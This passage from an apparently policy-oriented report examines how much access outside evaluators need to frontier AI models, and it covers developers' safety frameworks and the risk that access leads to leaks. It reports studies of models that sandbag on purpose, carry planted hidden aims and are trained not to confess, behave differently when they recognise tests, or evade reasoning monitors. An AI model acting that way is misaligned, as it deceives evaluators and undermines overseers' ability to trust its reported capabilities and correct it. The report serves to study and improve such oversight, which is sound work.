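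So the method was much better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. Removing it may be enough for an evaluator checking a capability threshold, since the threshold depends on what the model can do, whatever the reason for an earlier low score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now. It requires only modest access, because an evaluator can fine-tune a model through the developer's servers.

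The experiment also weakens the assumption that a helpful-only model will show everything it can do. When Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models not to refuse, the models' scores did not improve. Such training addresses open refusals, but a sandbagging model gives wrong answers instead of refusing.

This study had only one team of auditors and ten models, including five in a practice game, which is too few to estimate reliable detection rates. The sandbagging was also artificial. A password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms in pursuit of some goal. It may also be harder to detect, because deliberate sandbagging might show up in a model's written reasoning, and these models could sandbag without reasoning about it.

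### When better prompts win

Other researchers have looked for hidden aims instead of hidden abilities. Marks and colleagues (2025) gave human teams a model that its developers had secretly trained to pursue high reward scores, and three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times with different tools.

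Researchers made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or inventing citations about AI safety, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each run. It found the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs when it had only ordinary chat.

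The best tool, a black-box one, raised the agent's success rate to 58.0 percent. A second AI model wrote many varied pieces of text, and the target model continued them outside the usual chat format, where its training to conceal faults had less effect. One white-box tool pushed the model's activations towards honesty, but it lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent because the altered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them. Another white-box tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, it raised the agent's successes from one run in 16 to eight, while two of the prompting tools raised them to 15.

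This is the strongest evidence that deeper access isn't automatically better. It also fits with Taylor and colleagues' results, because many of the planted behaviours show up in ordinary answers if someone asks the right question, whereas Cedar's builders had designed its answers to reveal nothing. The results may reflect the agent's limits as much as the tools'. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion, so a human expert might get more out of the same white-box tools.

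The results also don't show that the public product is enough. The most successful tool needs control over the raw text that goes into the model, which a chat window doesn't offer. Even with that tool, the agent missed the behaviour in 42 percent of runs. The hardest models to audit had been trained on examples of the behaviour and then given the stronger training against confessing. On those models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which has a stake in how much access outsiders need, but they released the models and the code, so others can rerun the comparison.

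*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out another advantage of black-box tests, which is that their results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. It also treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit. A probe or a fine-tuned copy gives information about a model that nobody will actually use. To find out whether the filters on a public product stop a certain request, the evaluator should send the request to that product.

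### Models that recognise tests

This advantage shrinks if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) compares this risk to Volkswagen's cars, which met emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. Volkswagen's engineers did that on purpose, but a language model could do something similar without anyone intending it, because tests often look different from real use.

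Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for this in six open models. They built a probe from the difference between each model's activations when a prompt introduced the other party as a real user and when it introduced an AI evaluator. Given one real user's message and one benchmark question, the probe at its best layer in each model correctly identified which was which more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to benchmark questions contained no sign that it had noticed a test.

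An evaluator who read only the answers would have concluded that the models almost never noticed they were being tested. The probe's results suggest that they noticed more often, but not conclusively. Benchmark questions differ from real conversations in style, and the probe may have partly detected that difference. For individual prompts, its scores had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned a test. However, when the researchers pushed activations in the "test" direction, the models mentioned tests more often, so the direction has at least some connection to the behaviour.

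Some evidence also comes from frontier models. Anthropic reported that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests, according to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of test recognition, unsafe behaviour increased, and one trial found misaligned behaviour 8 percent of the time. Outsiders who can only query a model could not run that check. Such steering can also damage a model, so the 8 percent figure doesn't predict how the model behaves in ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering sometimes made one of their models return nothing.

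They also describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model had said so often that it was being tested that the evaluator no longer trusted the results. The black-box evidence was still useful in one way, because it showed the evaluator that the test had failed. If the model had recognised tests just as often but not mentioned it, the evaluator would have written a reassuring report. Heidari and colleagues cite earlier work in which test recognition seemed to increase with model size, although the biggest of their own six models mentioned it least.

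### Astra's written reasoning

Evaluators with black-box access often rely on a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something, and this evidence may be getting worse. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how easily people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, in a model card quoted by The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). Monitorability is the extent to which the written reasoning contains information that would reveal the model's misbehaviour, according to a passage from the same card quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. OpenAI measured it in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it tried to get the model to evade its monitors.

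In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that this evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. So Astra may well behave better than its predecessor while giving outsiders less evidence to confirm it.

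The model's design may be part of the cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) relays The Information's report that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique. It is therefore unclear how much of Astra's reasoning never appears as text. If the share grows in later models, evaluators will learn less from black-box access even when developers don't cut anything. They would then have to look for the missing reasoning in the activations, with the same kinds of tools that gave mixed results on Cedar and in AuditBench.

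### Which claims need which access

The access an outsider needs depends on what the developer is claiming. It is easy to show that a model has a dangerous ability, because one verified success is enough, but much harder to show that something is absent.

| Claim | Access needed to check it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Queries, preferably to a helpful-only model | A failure proves little |
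| The public product blocks a dangerous request | Queries to the real product, with the filters on and then off | Covers only the attacks that evaluators tried |
| A failure is rarer than a stated rate | Large numbers of realistic samples, or output probabilities for short, known answers | Says nothing about untested triggers |
| The model cannot do a dangerous task | A helpful-only model that evaluators can fine-tune, with enough time to do it | Needs good examples or a way to judge answers |
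| A thief could not restore an ability that the developer removed | Freedom to change the weights and internal states | Stronger attacks may appear later |
| The model behaves the same outside tests | Activations and the ability to alter them, plus realistic tests | Probes give false alarms, and steering can damage the model |
| The model has no hidden aim or backdoor | White-box access and training data | No current method can establish this |

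Many of the questions behind capability thresholds can be answered with just the access in the first row. If a helpful-only model with visible reasoning completes the dangerous task, it has crossed the threshold, and nobody has to interpret its activations to establish that. If it fails, black-box tests give poor support for the claim that it cannot do the task. Every decision to place a model below a threshold, including Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, is a claim of this kind, and these decisions let a developer keep its weaker safeguards.

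Fine-tuning would help most with such claims, and it doesn't depend on mature interpretability, but it requires examples to train on. A cleared expert could write a correct example for a known weapon. A correct example may not exist for a novel weapon, in which case evaluators would have to train the model on related tasks. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, training on related tasks unlocked the hidden abilities of the model that sandbagged on nearly everything, but not those of the model that sandbagged only on hacking.

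## When does the risk of access outweigh its value?

Deeper access can reveal flaws that queries miss, but it also creates another way for the model to leak. A simple calculation, devised for this report, can compare the two effects. Its numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

### The break-even point

The calculation uses five quantities:

- P is the chance that the model has a serious flaw the developer hasn't detected, such as a dangerous ability that its tests missed.
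- H is the harm if outsiders miss the flaw too.
- Δd is the amount that deeper access adds to the outsiders' chance of finding it.
- Δq is the amount that deeper access adds to the chance of a leak.
- L is the harm a leak would do, in the same units as H.

Deeper access prevents an expected harm of P × H × Δd and adds an expected harm of Δq × L. It pays when the first is larger:

P × H × Δd > Δq × L

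If P = 5 percent, H = 200, Δd = 0.3 and L = 1,000, the gain is 0.05 × 200 × 0.3 = 3. Deeper access is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of a leak by less than 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 percentage points, even though a leak in this example does five times as much harm as a missed flaw.

If the model were ten times as dangerous, H would be 2,000 and L would be 10,000. The gain would rise to 30, but the limit on added leak risk would still be 0.3 percentage points. Greater danger alone is therefore no reason to reduce access. The developer would need another reason, such as better-funded thieves raising Δq.

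Greater danger can also make access more valuable. Anthropic had more trouble judging whether Mythos 5 had crossed the higher weapons threshold than it had with earlier models. If that kind of difficulty raised P from 5 to 20 percent, the limit would rise to 1.2 percentage points.

H and L don't always grow together, though. Good filters on a public product lower H for a missed weapons ability by stopping some of the people who would misuse it, but they don't lower L if someone steals the weights, because a thief can run the model without the filters. A developer with strong filters therefore has a better argument for restricting access, at least for misuse. The argument is weaker for a hidden aim in a model the company uses internally, because filters on the public product wouldn't reduce that harm.

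### How many evaluators are worth having?

Suppose each evaluator has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others, and adds 0.1 percentage points of leak risk. P × H is 10, so the first evaluator prevents an expected harm of 5. The second helps only if the first missed the flaw, so it prevents 2.5, and each further evaluator prevents half as much as the one before.

| Evaluator added | Harm prevented if H = 200 | Harm prevented if H = 2,000 |
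|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 50 |
| Second | 2.5 | 25 |
| Third | 1.25 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| Fifth | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| Sixth | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| Seventh | 0.08 | 0.8 |

When the harm of a leak (L) is 100, each evaluator adds 0.1 to the expected leak harm, and six evaluators are worth having. If L rises to 1,000, each evaluator adds 1, and only three are worth having. But if the harm of a missed flaw (H) also rises tenfold, to 2,000, the number goes back to six. A developer that considered only the growing harm of a leak would drop half its evaluators, which would be a mistake if the harm of missed flaws had grown by the same factor.

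These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. The next table varies one assumption at a time, with H at 200 unless the row lists a different value.

| Assumption | Evaluators worth having if L starts at 100 | If L starts at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6 | 3 |
| The developer acts on only half of the flaws that evaluators find | 5 | 2 |
| No evaluator can find a quarter of the flaws, and each finds two-thirds of the rest | 4 | 2 |
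| Safeguards cut the leak risk per evaluator to a tenth | 9 | 6 |
| Open models halve L | 7 | 4 |
| Open models halve both L and H | 6 | 3 |

If the developer ignores every finding and nobody else can act on them, no outsiders should have access to the model, because access would risk leaks without preventing any harm.

### Shared blind spots

Real evaluators are unlikely to miss flaws independently, because some flaws are hard for everyone to find. Software engineers met this problem when they tried to improve reliability by having separate teams write the same program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) reports that theoretical work from the same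 decade attributed these shared failures to some inputs being difficult for everyone, even people working separately.

Checkers can also share a faulty source. The second of these papers describes two ways of checking a satellite catalogue. Both used the same constants, so they could never disagree about an error in those constants. Someone found the errors only by going back to the catalogue's own definitions. Evaluators would have a similar problem if a developer gave them all the same badly configured test version of a model.

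*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges, tested on 1,000 items, were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. These shared errors are the more relevant result here, because evaluators looking for a flaw don't vote, and it may be enough for one of them to find it. The exact rates probably don't carry over to human teams.

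In the row of the table with shared blind spots, each evaluator still finds half of all flaws, but together they can't find more than three-quarters, however many there are. If L is 1,000 and the developer already has two evaluators, adding a third of the same kind would prevent an expected harm of 0.56. If deeper access instead let one of the existing two find half of the flaws that nobody can currently find, it would prevent an expected harm of 1.25. Deeper access would therefore reduce expected harm overall if it added less than 0.125 percentage points of leak risk.

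This is the best argument in the calculation for giving fewer people deeper access, but it works only if deeper access reveals flaws that the other evaluators can't find. A group with different expertise might also find such flaws without seeing the model's internals. Even evaluators whose findings overlap can be worth having, since *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* also cites work by Hatton finding that several versions of a program may improve reliability without being independent.

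### More checkers can change behaviour

The calculation also assumes that each evaluator works equally hard no matter how many others there are. Scott Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) questioned a similar assumption about guards at nuclear sites, warning that adding guards can increase the risk they are meant to reduce. More guards mean a greater chance that one works for the attackers. Guards may also become less careful when they expect colleagues to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. An evaluator could shirk in the same way, and so could a developer that relied on outsiders to catch its mistakes, which would raise P.

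In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument. When the number of guards grew but the capacity to supervise them did not, infiltration became more likely, and security began to fall before it reached the intended level. Similarly, if a developer added evaluators without adding staff to vet and monitor them, the tenth evaluator might bring more leak risk than the first.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that larger groups can also be safer because they have enough people for a two-person rule, where nobody does a critical task alone. An evaluator with at least two staff could use the same rule for sessions with an unfiltered model.

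Bunn also showed that Sagan's result depends heavily on how extra guards are assumed to reduce effectiveness. In Sagan's example, the first guard is 75 percent effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard, and the force never became useless. No public data showed which assumption was right, and the same data are missing for AI evaluators.

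### Safeguards cost something too

When L is 1,000, cutting the leak risk per evaluator by 90% raises the number of evaluators worth giving access from three to six. Making a leak 90% less harmful has the same effect. But Charnock and colleagues warn that safeguards take staff time and experience that a company may lack. They suggest shared standards to shorten negotiations and a dedicated liaison to coordinate the work.

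Safeguards may also make evaluators less effective. A control that halves both the leak risk and the gain in detection does not change the break-even point. Developers should therefore prefer controls that don't interfere with testing, such as logins that expire when the work ends.

### What the debate over publication adds

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked a similar question about publishing AI research that people could misuse. When OpenAI initially withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, both the company and its critics borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe thought those arguments might not apply to AI.

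They argue that publication helps attackers only if the attackers couldn't have obtained the knowledge anyway and are able to use it. It helps defenders only if a fix exists and people adopt it. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically, but locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system.

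Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than it would in software. AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can easily patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They also say that greater potential harm amplifies the effects of disclosure in both directions, much as raising H and L together does here.

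Giving evaluators access to a model should favor defenders more than publishing research does. Published research reaches attackers and defenders at once, but an evaluator's access helps attackers only if the evaluator misuses it or something leaks. Problems are also easier to fix when the developer hosts the model, because it can add a filter for every user or delay the release. Stolen weights favor attackers, since no later fix will reach the thief's copy.

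L depends on who gets the leaked material. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to use a piece of knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A government that can build its own frontier model may gain little from stolen weights, while a group that can run a large model but can't afford to train one would gain far more.

L should therefore fall once attackers can download an open model with similar abilities. If the flaw allows misuse, H falls too, because attackers can use the open model instead of exploiting the closed one. If both halve, the right number of evaluators stays the same. If the flaw is a hidden aim in the closed model, the open model lowers L but not H, which favours more access.

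Shevlane and Dafoe would object to part of this, because they don't think researchers should excuse publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing or that the existing literature already contains most of it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule is a good reason not to reduce L just because a rival might release an open model next year. But it seems too strict for a model that people have already downloaded, where a leak would add little to what attackers can do.

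### The missing measurements

There are no good estimates of Δq. A "high" rating from Hurel and colleagues means that an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access, but it doesn't measure how often such attacks happen. They acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that companies disclose few incidents. Charnock and colleagues call leaks "unlikely" but give no probability.

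Researchers have measured detection by planting flaws in models, with mixed results. Nobody knows how well these tests predict success against real flaws in frontier models. Δd also varies with the question being studied. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* found that sampling a model's answers was enough for many evaluations in 2023, but it may not be enough for similar evaluations of future models. Estimating P would require a record of how often developers have wrongly placed a model below a threshold, and no such record exists.

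Only the ratio of H to L matters, not their individual sizes. Even so, if P, Δd and that ratio could each be three times higher or lower than in the first example, the acceptable leak risk could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 8 percentage points. A developer and a critic could therefore both use this calculation honestly and disagree completely about access.

They could also disagree about whose losses count. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often undertake outside assessments the law doesn't require, and infer that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks. Those decisions suggest that companies find some access worthwhile, but a company may weigh its own losses more heavily than the public's. Suppose it bears half the harm from a leak, because it loses trade secrets, but only a tenth of the harm from a missed flaw. In the first example, its own limit on added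 leak risk would be 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for everyone together.

Some of these quantities could be measured. Bunn recommended using data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. Security testers could try to steal a dummy model through an evaluator's accounts, which would give some evidence about Δq. For Δd, researchers could plant flaws in a frontier model and give comparable teams different levels of access to it. Bunn notes that nuclear exercises are less realistic because guards know when they are happening, and wants independent teams to design them. AI tests would need independent designers too, because developers and evaluators both have an interest in how much access the results support.

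## What do developers' safety frameworks promise outsiders?

Without good estimates of the benefits and risks, each developer decides for itself how much outside access to give. In their frontier safety frameworks, Anthropic and OpenAI describe in detail how they will protect a dangerous model, but promise much less about which outsiders may examine it. The frameworks are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Anthropic revised its framework eight times between September 2023 and July 2026.

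### What changes at a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. These include classifiers, security controls, and bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding ways around the classifiers. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers.

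At CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic plans to extend these protections to more kinds of use. It also recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security, roughly the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. But it does not commit to meeting that standard on its own, because it fears that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

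OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has stricter written terms. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards against malicious users, which means giving the model only to people OpenAI doesn't expect to misuse it.

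Both companies say that a dangerous model may have fewer users, but their clauses on outside testing don't call for less testing as models become more dangerous.

| Question | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What happens to security? | At least ASL-3 controls at both weapons thresholds | Stronger controls at High; at Critical, development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
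| What happens to deployment? | Classifiers and monitoring, with exemptions for trusted users | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Does a threshold change outside access? | Not at the weapons thresholds; passing the AI research threshold can trigger a review | OpenAI "may" seek outside tests of safeguards, particularly above High |
| Is outside review required? | Only if a model has passed the AI research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted, or if Anthropic's oversight trust asks | No |
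| Who chooses the reviewer? | Anthropic, with the trust's approval | OpenAI |
| What does the reviewer see? | The Risk Report, with legal redactions only | The clauses on outside testing don't specify |
| Is the result public? | Yes for a required review, minus confidential details; a review for the trust can be private | The clauses on outside testing don't specify |

### When outsiders get a review

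Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months to explain the dangers of its models and why it went ahead with those models. It hopes to make outside review of these reports normal practice, but requires review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Either Anthropic's leaders or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, decides whether the redactions are that serious. The trust can also ask for a review in other cases.

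The AI research threshold is high. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to keep accelerating.

The weapons thresholds don't trigger an outside review. Anthropic could decide that a model had reached CB-2 and publish a heavily redacted report about it without one, unless the trust asked for a review or the model had also passed the AI research threshold. This is a serious gap because companies have the best reasons to redact weapons research, and readers of the public version may learn least about it.

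When the policy does require a review, it gives the reviewer substantial independence and access. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. Anthropic may withhold only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can't withhold material just because it is sensitive or might leak, so danger alone isn't enough to keep information from the reviewer. The reviewer must protect confidential details, such as the model's architecture, but may otherwise publish any criticism.

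Anthropic promises outside reviewers a document and some time for follow-up questions, but not access to the model. A reviewer could notice that a test gave the model too few resources, as the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 did, but would have no right to rerun the test.

Reviews that the policy doesn't require can have weaker terms. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* places SecureBio in the lowest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing, where evaluators need approval to publish.

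OpenAI leaves outside testing to its own judgement. It will work with independent evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". It may also ask outsiders to attack its safeguards, and says it is most likely to do so for models above High. The wording favours more outside testing for more dangerous models, but OpenAI can decline to arrange any.

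Outside assessors don't always get access to the model. OpenAI has asked them to review its methods and evidence, and it hopes to do this more often where limits on access or infrastructure make it impractical for them to run the tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to address specific regulatory obligations, has a chapter on input from external experts.

### How OpenAI decides that a model is Critical

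OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is a good one to follow step by step, because GPT-6 Astra has crossed it. A model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It can also get there by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. Under the 2025 framework, the decision works like this:

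1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and compares the scores with warning levels it set beforehand. It has no duty to involve outsiders.
2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below the warning levels, the group can stop there. If it wants more evidence, it can order a "deep dive", and this is the first point where an independent evaluator might test the model.
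3. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It may ask outside experts for their opinion of the evidence.
4. Staff write a report on the planned safeguards, how well they work and what risk remains. OpenAI may invite outsiders to try to break the safeguards.
5. The group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. For major releases, OpenAI publishes its test results and reasoning, with redactions where it considers them necessary. Most outsiders see the evidence only at this stage.

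Outsiders can take part before the decision, but only if OpenAI invites them. OpenAI's own tests come first and largely determine whether anyone examines a model further, so a model that deliberately scored badly on them (sandbagging) might never reach an outside evaluator.

OpenAI has partly anticipated this problem. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model can sandbag, OpenAI plans to use better elicitation or a cautious upper estimate of its ability. But OpenAI has to suspect sandbagging first, and the auditors in Taylor and colleagues' experiment missed a sandbagging model even though they were looking for one.

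OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its model Astra might have reached the Critical level. It paused many research workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity until they could meet a tougher security standard (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. After further tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model had reached Critical.

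OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that point. By August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, but its September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version.

### How security rules can shut evaluators out

A company's security rules can exclude outside evaluators even if the company never decided to exclude them. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans for ASL-3 security. Anyone who needed access to a model's weights would have to use a hardware login device, give a justification and get an employee's approval. Access would be temporary and come with as few permissions as possible. Only approved software could run on company machines, and each employee's role would determine what they could see.

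These rules make sense as protection against thieves, but without an exception they would also block an outside evaluator who wants to read a model's activations with a new probe. The evaluator isn't an employee, so no existing role comes with the right permissions. The probe isn't approved software, and the access may expire before the evaluator has finished interpreting the first results. An exception would have to cover who vets the evaluator, which machines the evaluator may use, how the company approves new software and when access ends.

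The same plans include an exception to the filters, which lets Anthropic adjust safeguards for purposes such as safety testing after checking a partner's trustworthiness and intended use. The policy that took effect that month also allowed safety testers to work under access controls and monitoring, while a model for general release had to pass intensive red-teaming (attempts to break its safeguards). Anthropic could therefore give an evaluator an unfiltered model without breaking its own rules. The security plans include no similar exception for evaluators who need access to the model's internals.

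Anthropic's own reasoning suggests that it could have promised outside evaluators access without much extra risk. In May 2025 it decided that ASL-3 security didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders. Its main concern was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to that. It judged that the relatively few employees who could steal a model didn't significantly affect the risk. A few vetted evaluators working on the same machines probably wouldn't either.

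This argument is weaker at higher thresholds. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls strong enough that even a malicious employee with the highest access couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. It wants these controls to cover everyone up to the chief executive, so they would probably cover evaluators too.

Anthropic has already limited what some of its staff can see. Until July 2026, it promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives the other staff with regular clearance a version with minimal redactions. It explained that some information might be both important to the risk assessment and too sensitive to share so widely.

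If ordinary employees see less as models become more capable, embedded evaluators with the same access will see less too. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### From safety levels to Risk Reports

Anthropic's early policy gave outsiders more specific promises to check. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company originally committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next AI Safety Level. Each level came with a list of controls, so an outsider could at least ask whether Anthropic had carried out each one.

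Specific promises also make it easier to notice when a company changes course. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025 that the company had put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the promised detailed definition of ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4.

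Since rewriting its safety framework in February 2026, Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only to describe the protections it already has. It found lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make for a model's safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, the first of which is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment, but a review by Anthropic's own model is no substitute for one by an outsider.

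Readers can learn more from a good argument than from a checklist, because a company could complete every item and still have a dangerous model. But an argument is harder to check when the public version leaves out some of the evidence. Anthropic's change of approach has therefore made outside review more important, but its policy still leaves that review optional in most cases.

A required review would also come late. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the trust. The outside reviewer receives it within a week of that submission and has 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this. It also usually asks trusted outsiders for feedback on drafts, but doesn't promise to publish it.

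New models can go even longer without outside review. Each Risk Report covers models released up to a cutoff date. Anthropic can publish the report 30 days after that date and the next one six months later, so a model released just after the first cutoff might not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis sooner if a new public model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but the rule on outside review covers only Risk Reports.

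Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could catch a missed deadline or a skipped review, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic was right about what a model can do.

### Stated policy or side effect?

Developers' stated policy is to give the general public less access to dangerous models. An easily foreseeable side effect is that unaffiliated researchers also lose access, because a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions blocks them no matter who is asking.

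No stated policy reduces access for contracted evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) even gives a reason for deeper access. Anthropic can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it lets evaluators see that information and report their conclusions. This is the rule of deeper access for fewer people. But Anthropic hasn't built that rule into its weapons thresholds, so a model that crosses one doesn't automatically get a closer outside examination.

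One of Anthropic's safety goals could also make outsiders seem less necessary, giving the company less reason to keep inviting them. Anthropic aimed to develop an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounties combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system had met this goal by October 2026, based on a comparison with bounties on Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it still lists bug bounties among the protections it will maintain.

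Evaluators lose access mostly as a side effect of rules aimed at thieves and malicious users, and the frameworks do little to prevent this. Anthropic's policy calls for evaluations by external parties only "as appropriate", so the company did not break a promise when it halted outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models in the summer of 2026.

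## Who has had access to models past the thresholds?

The frameworks leave most outside testing to the companies' discretion, so the history of individual models is the best evidence on whether dangerous models get less scrutiny. That history is incomplete because developers often name some of their testers but rarely publish when each tester's access began and ended or exactly what it included.

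### From GPT-4 to the first thresholds

Accounts of outside testing usually start with GPT-4, which METR, then called ARC Evals, evaluated in partnership with OpenAI. METR published its report in March 2023, six months before Anthropic's first framework. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 12 such reports written in partnership with developers. The second, on GPT-4o, came almost 17 months after the first, in August 2024. Two more followed that year, then six in 2025 and two in 2026 by the end of September. METR takes no payment for this work, although developers provide access and free usage. Judging by this list, there was hardly any established practice of outside testing for the thresholds to interrupt.

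The first models past a threshold were released to the public. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3 protections. Apollo Research had tested an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training), according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High capability in biology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in September, after Apollo and AISI tested it for less than a week.

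Charnock and colleagues saw some improvement by January 2026, including longer tests and access to models' written reasoning. But they found that evaluators still had days rather than weeks for testing and often couldn't verify what developers told them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, but withheld it from the public largely because of its hacking abilities. According to a footnote in the model's system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold it, so the best-known case of a developer restricting a dangerous model did not result from a capability threshold.

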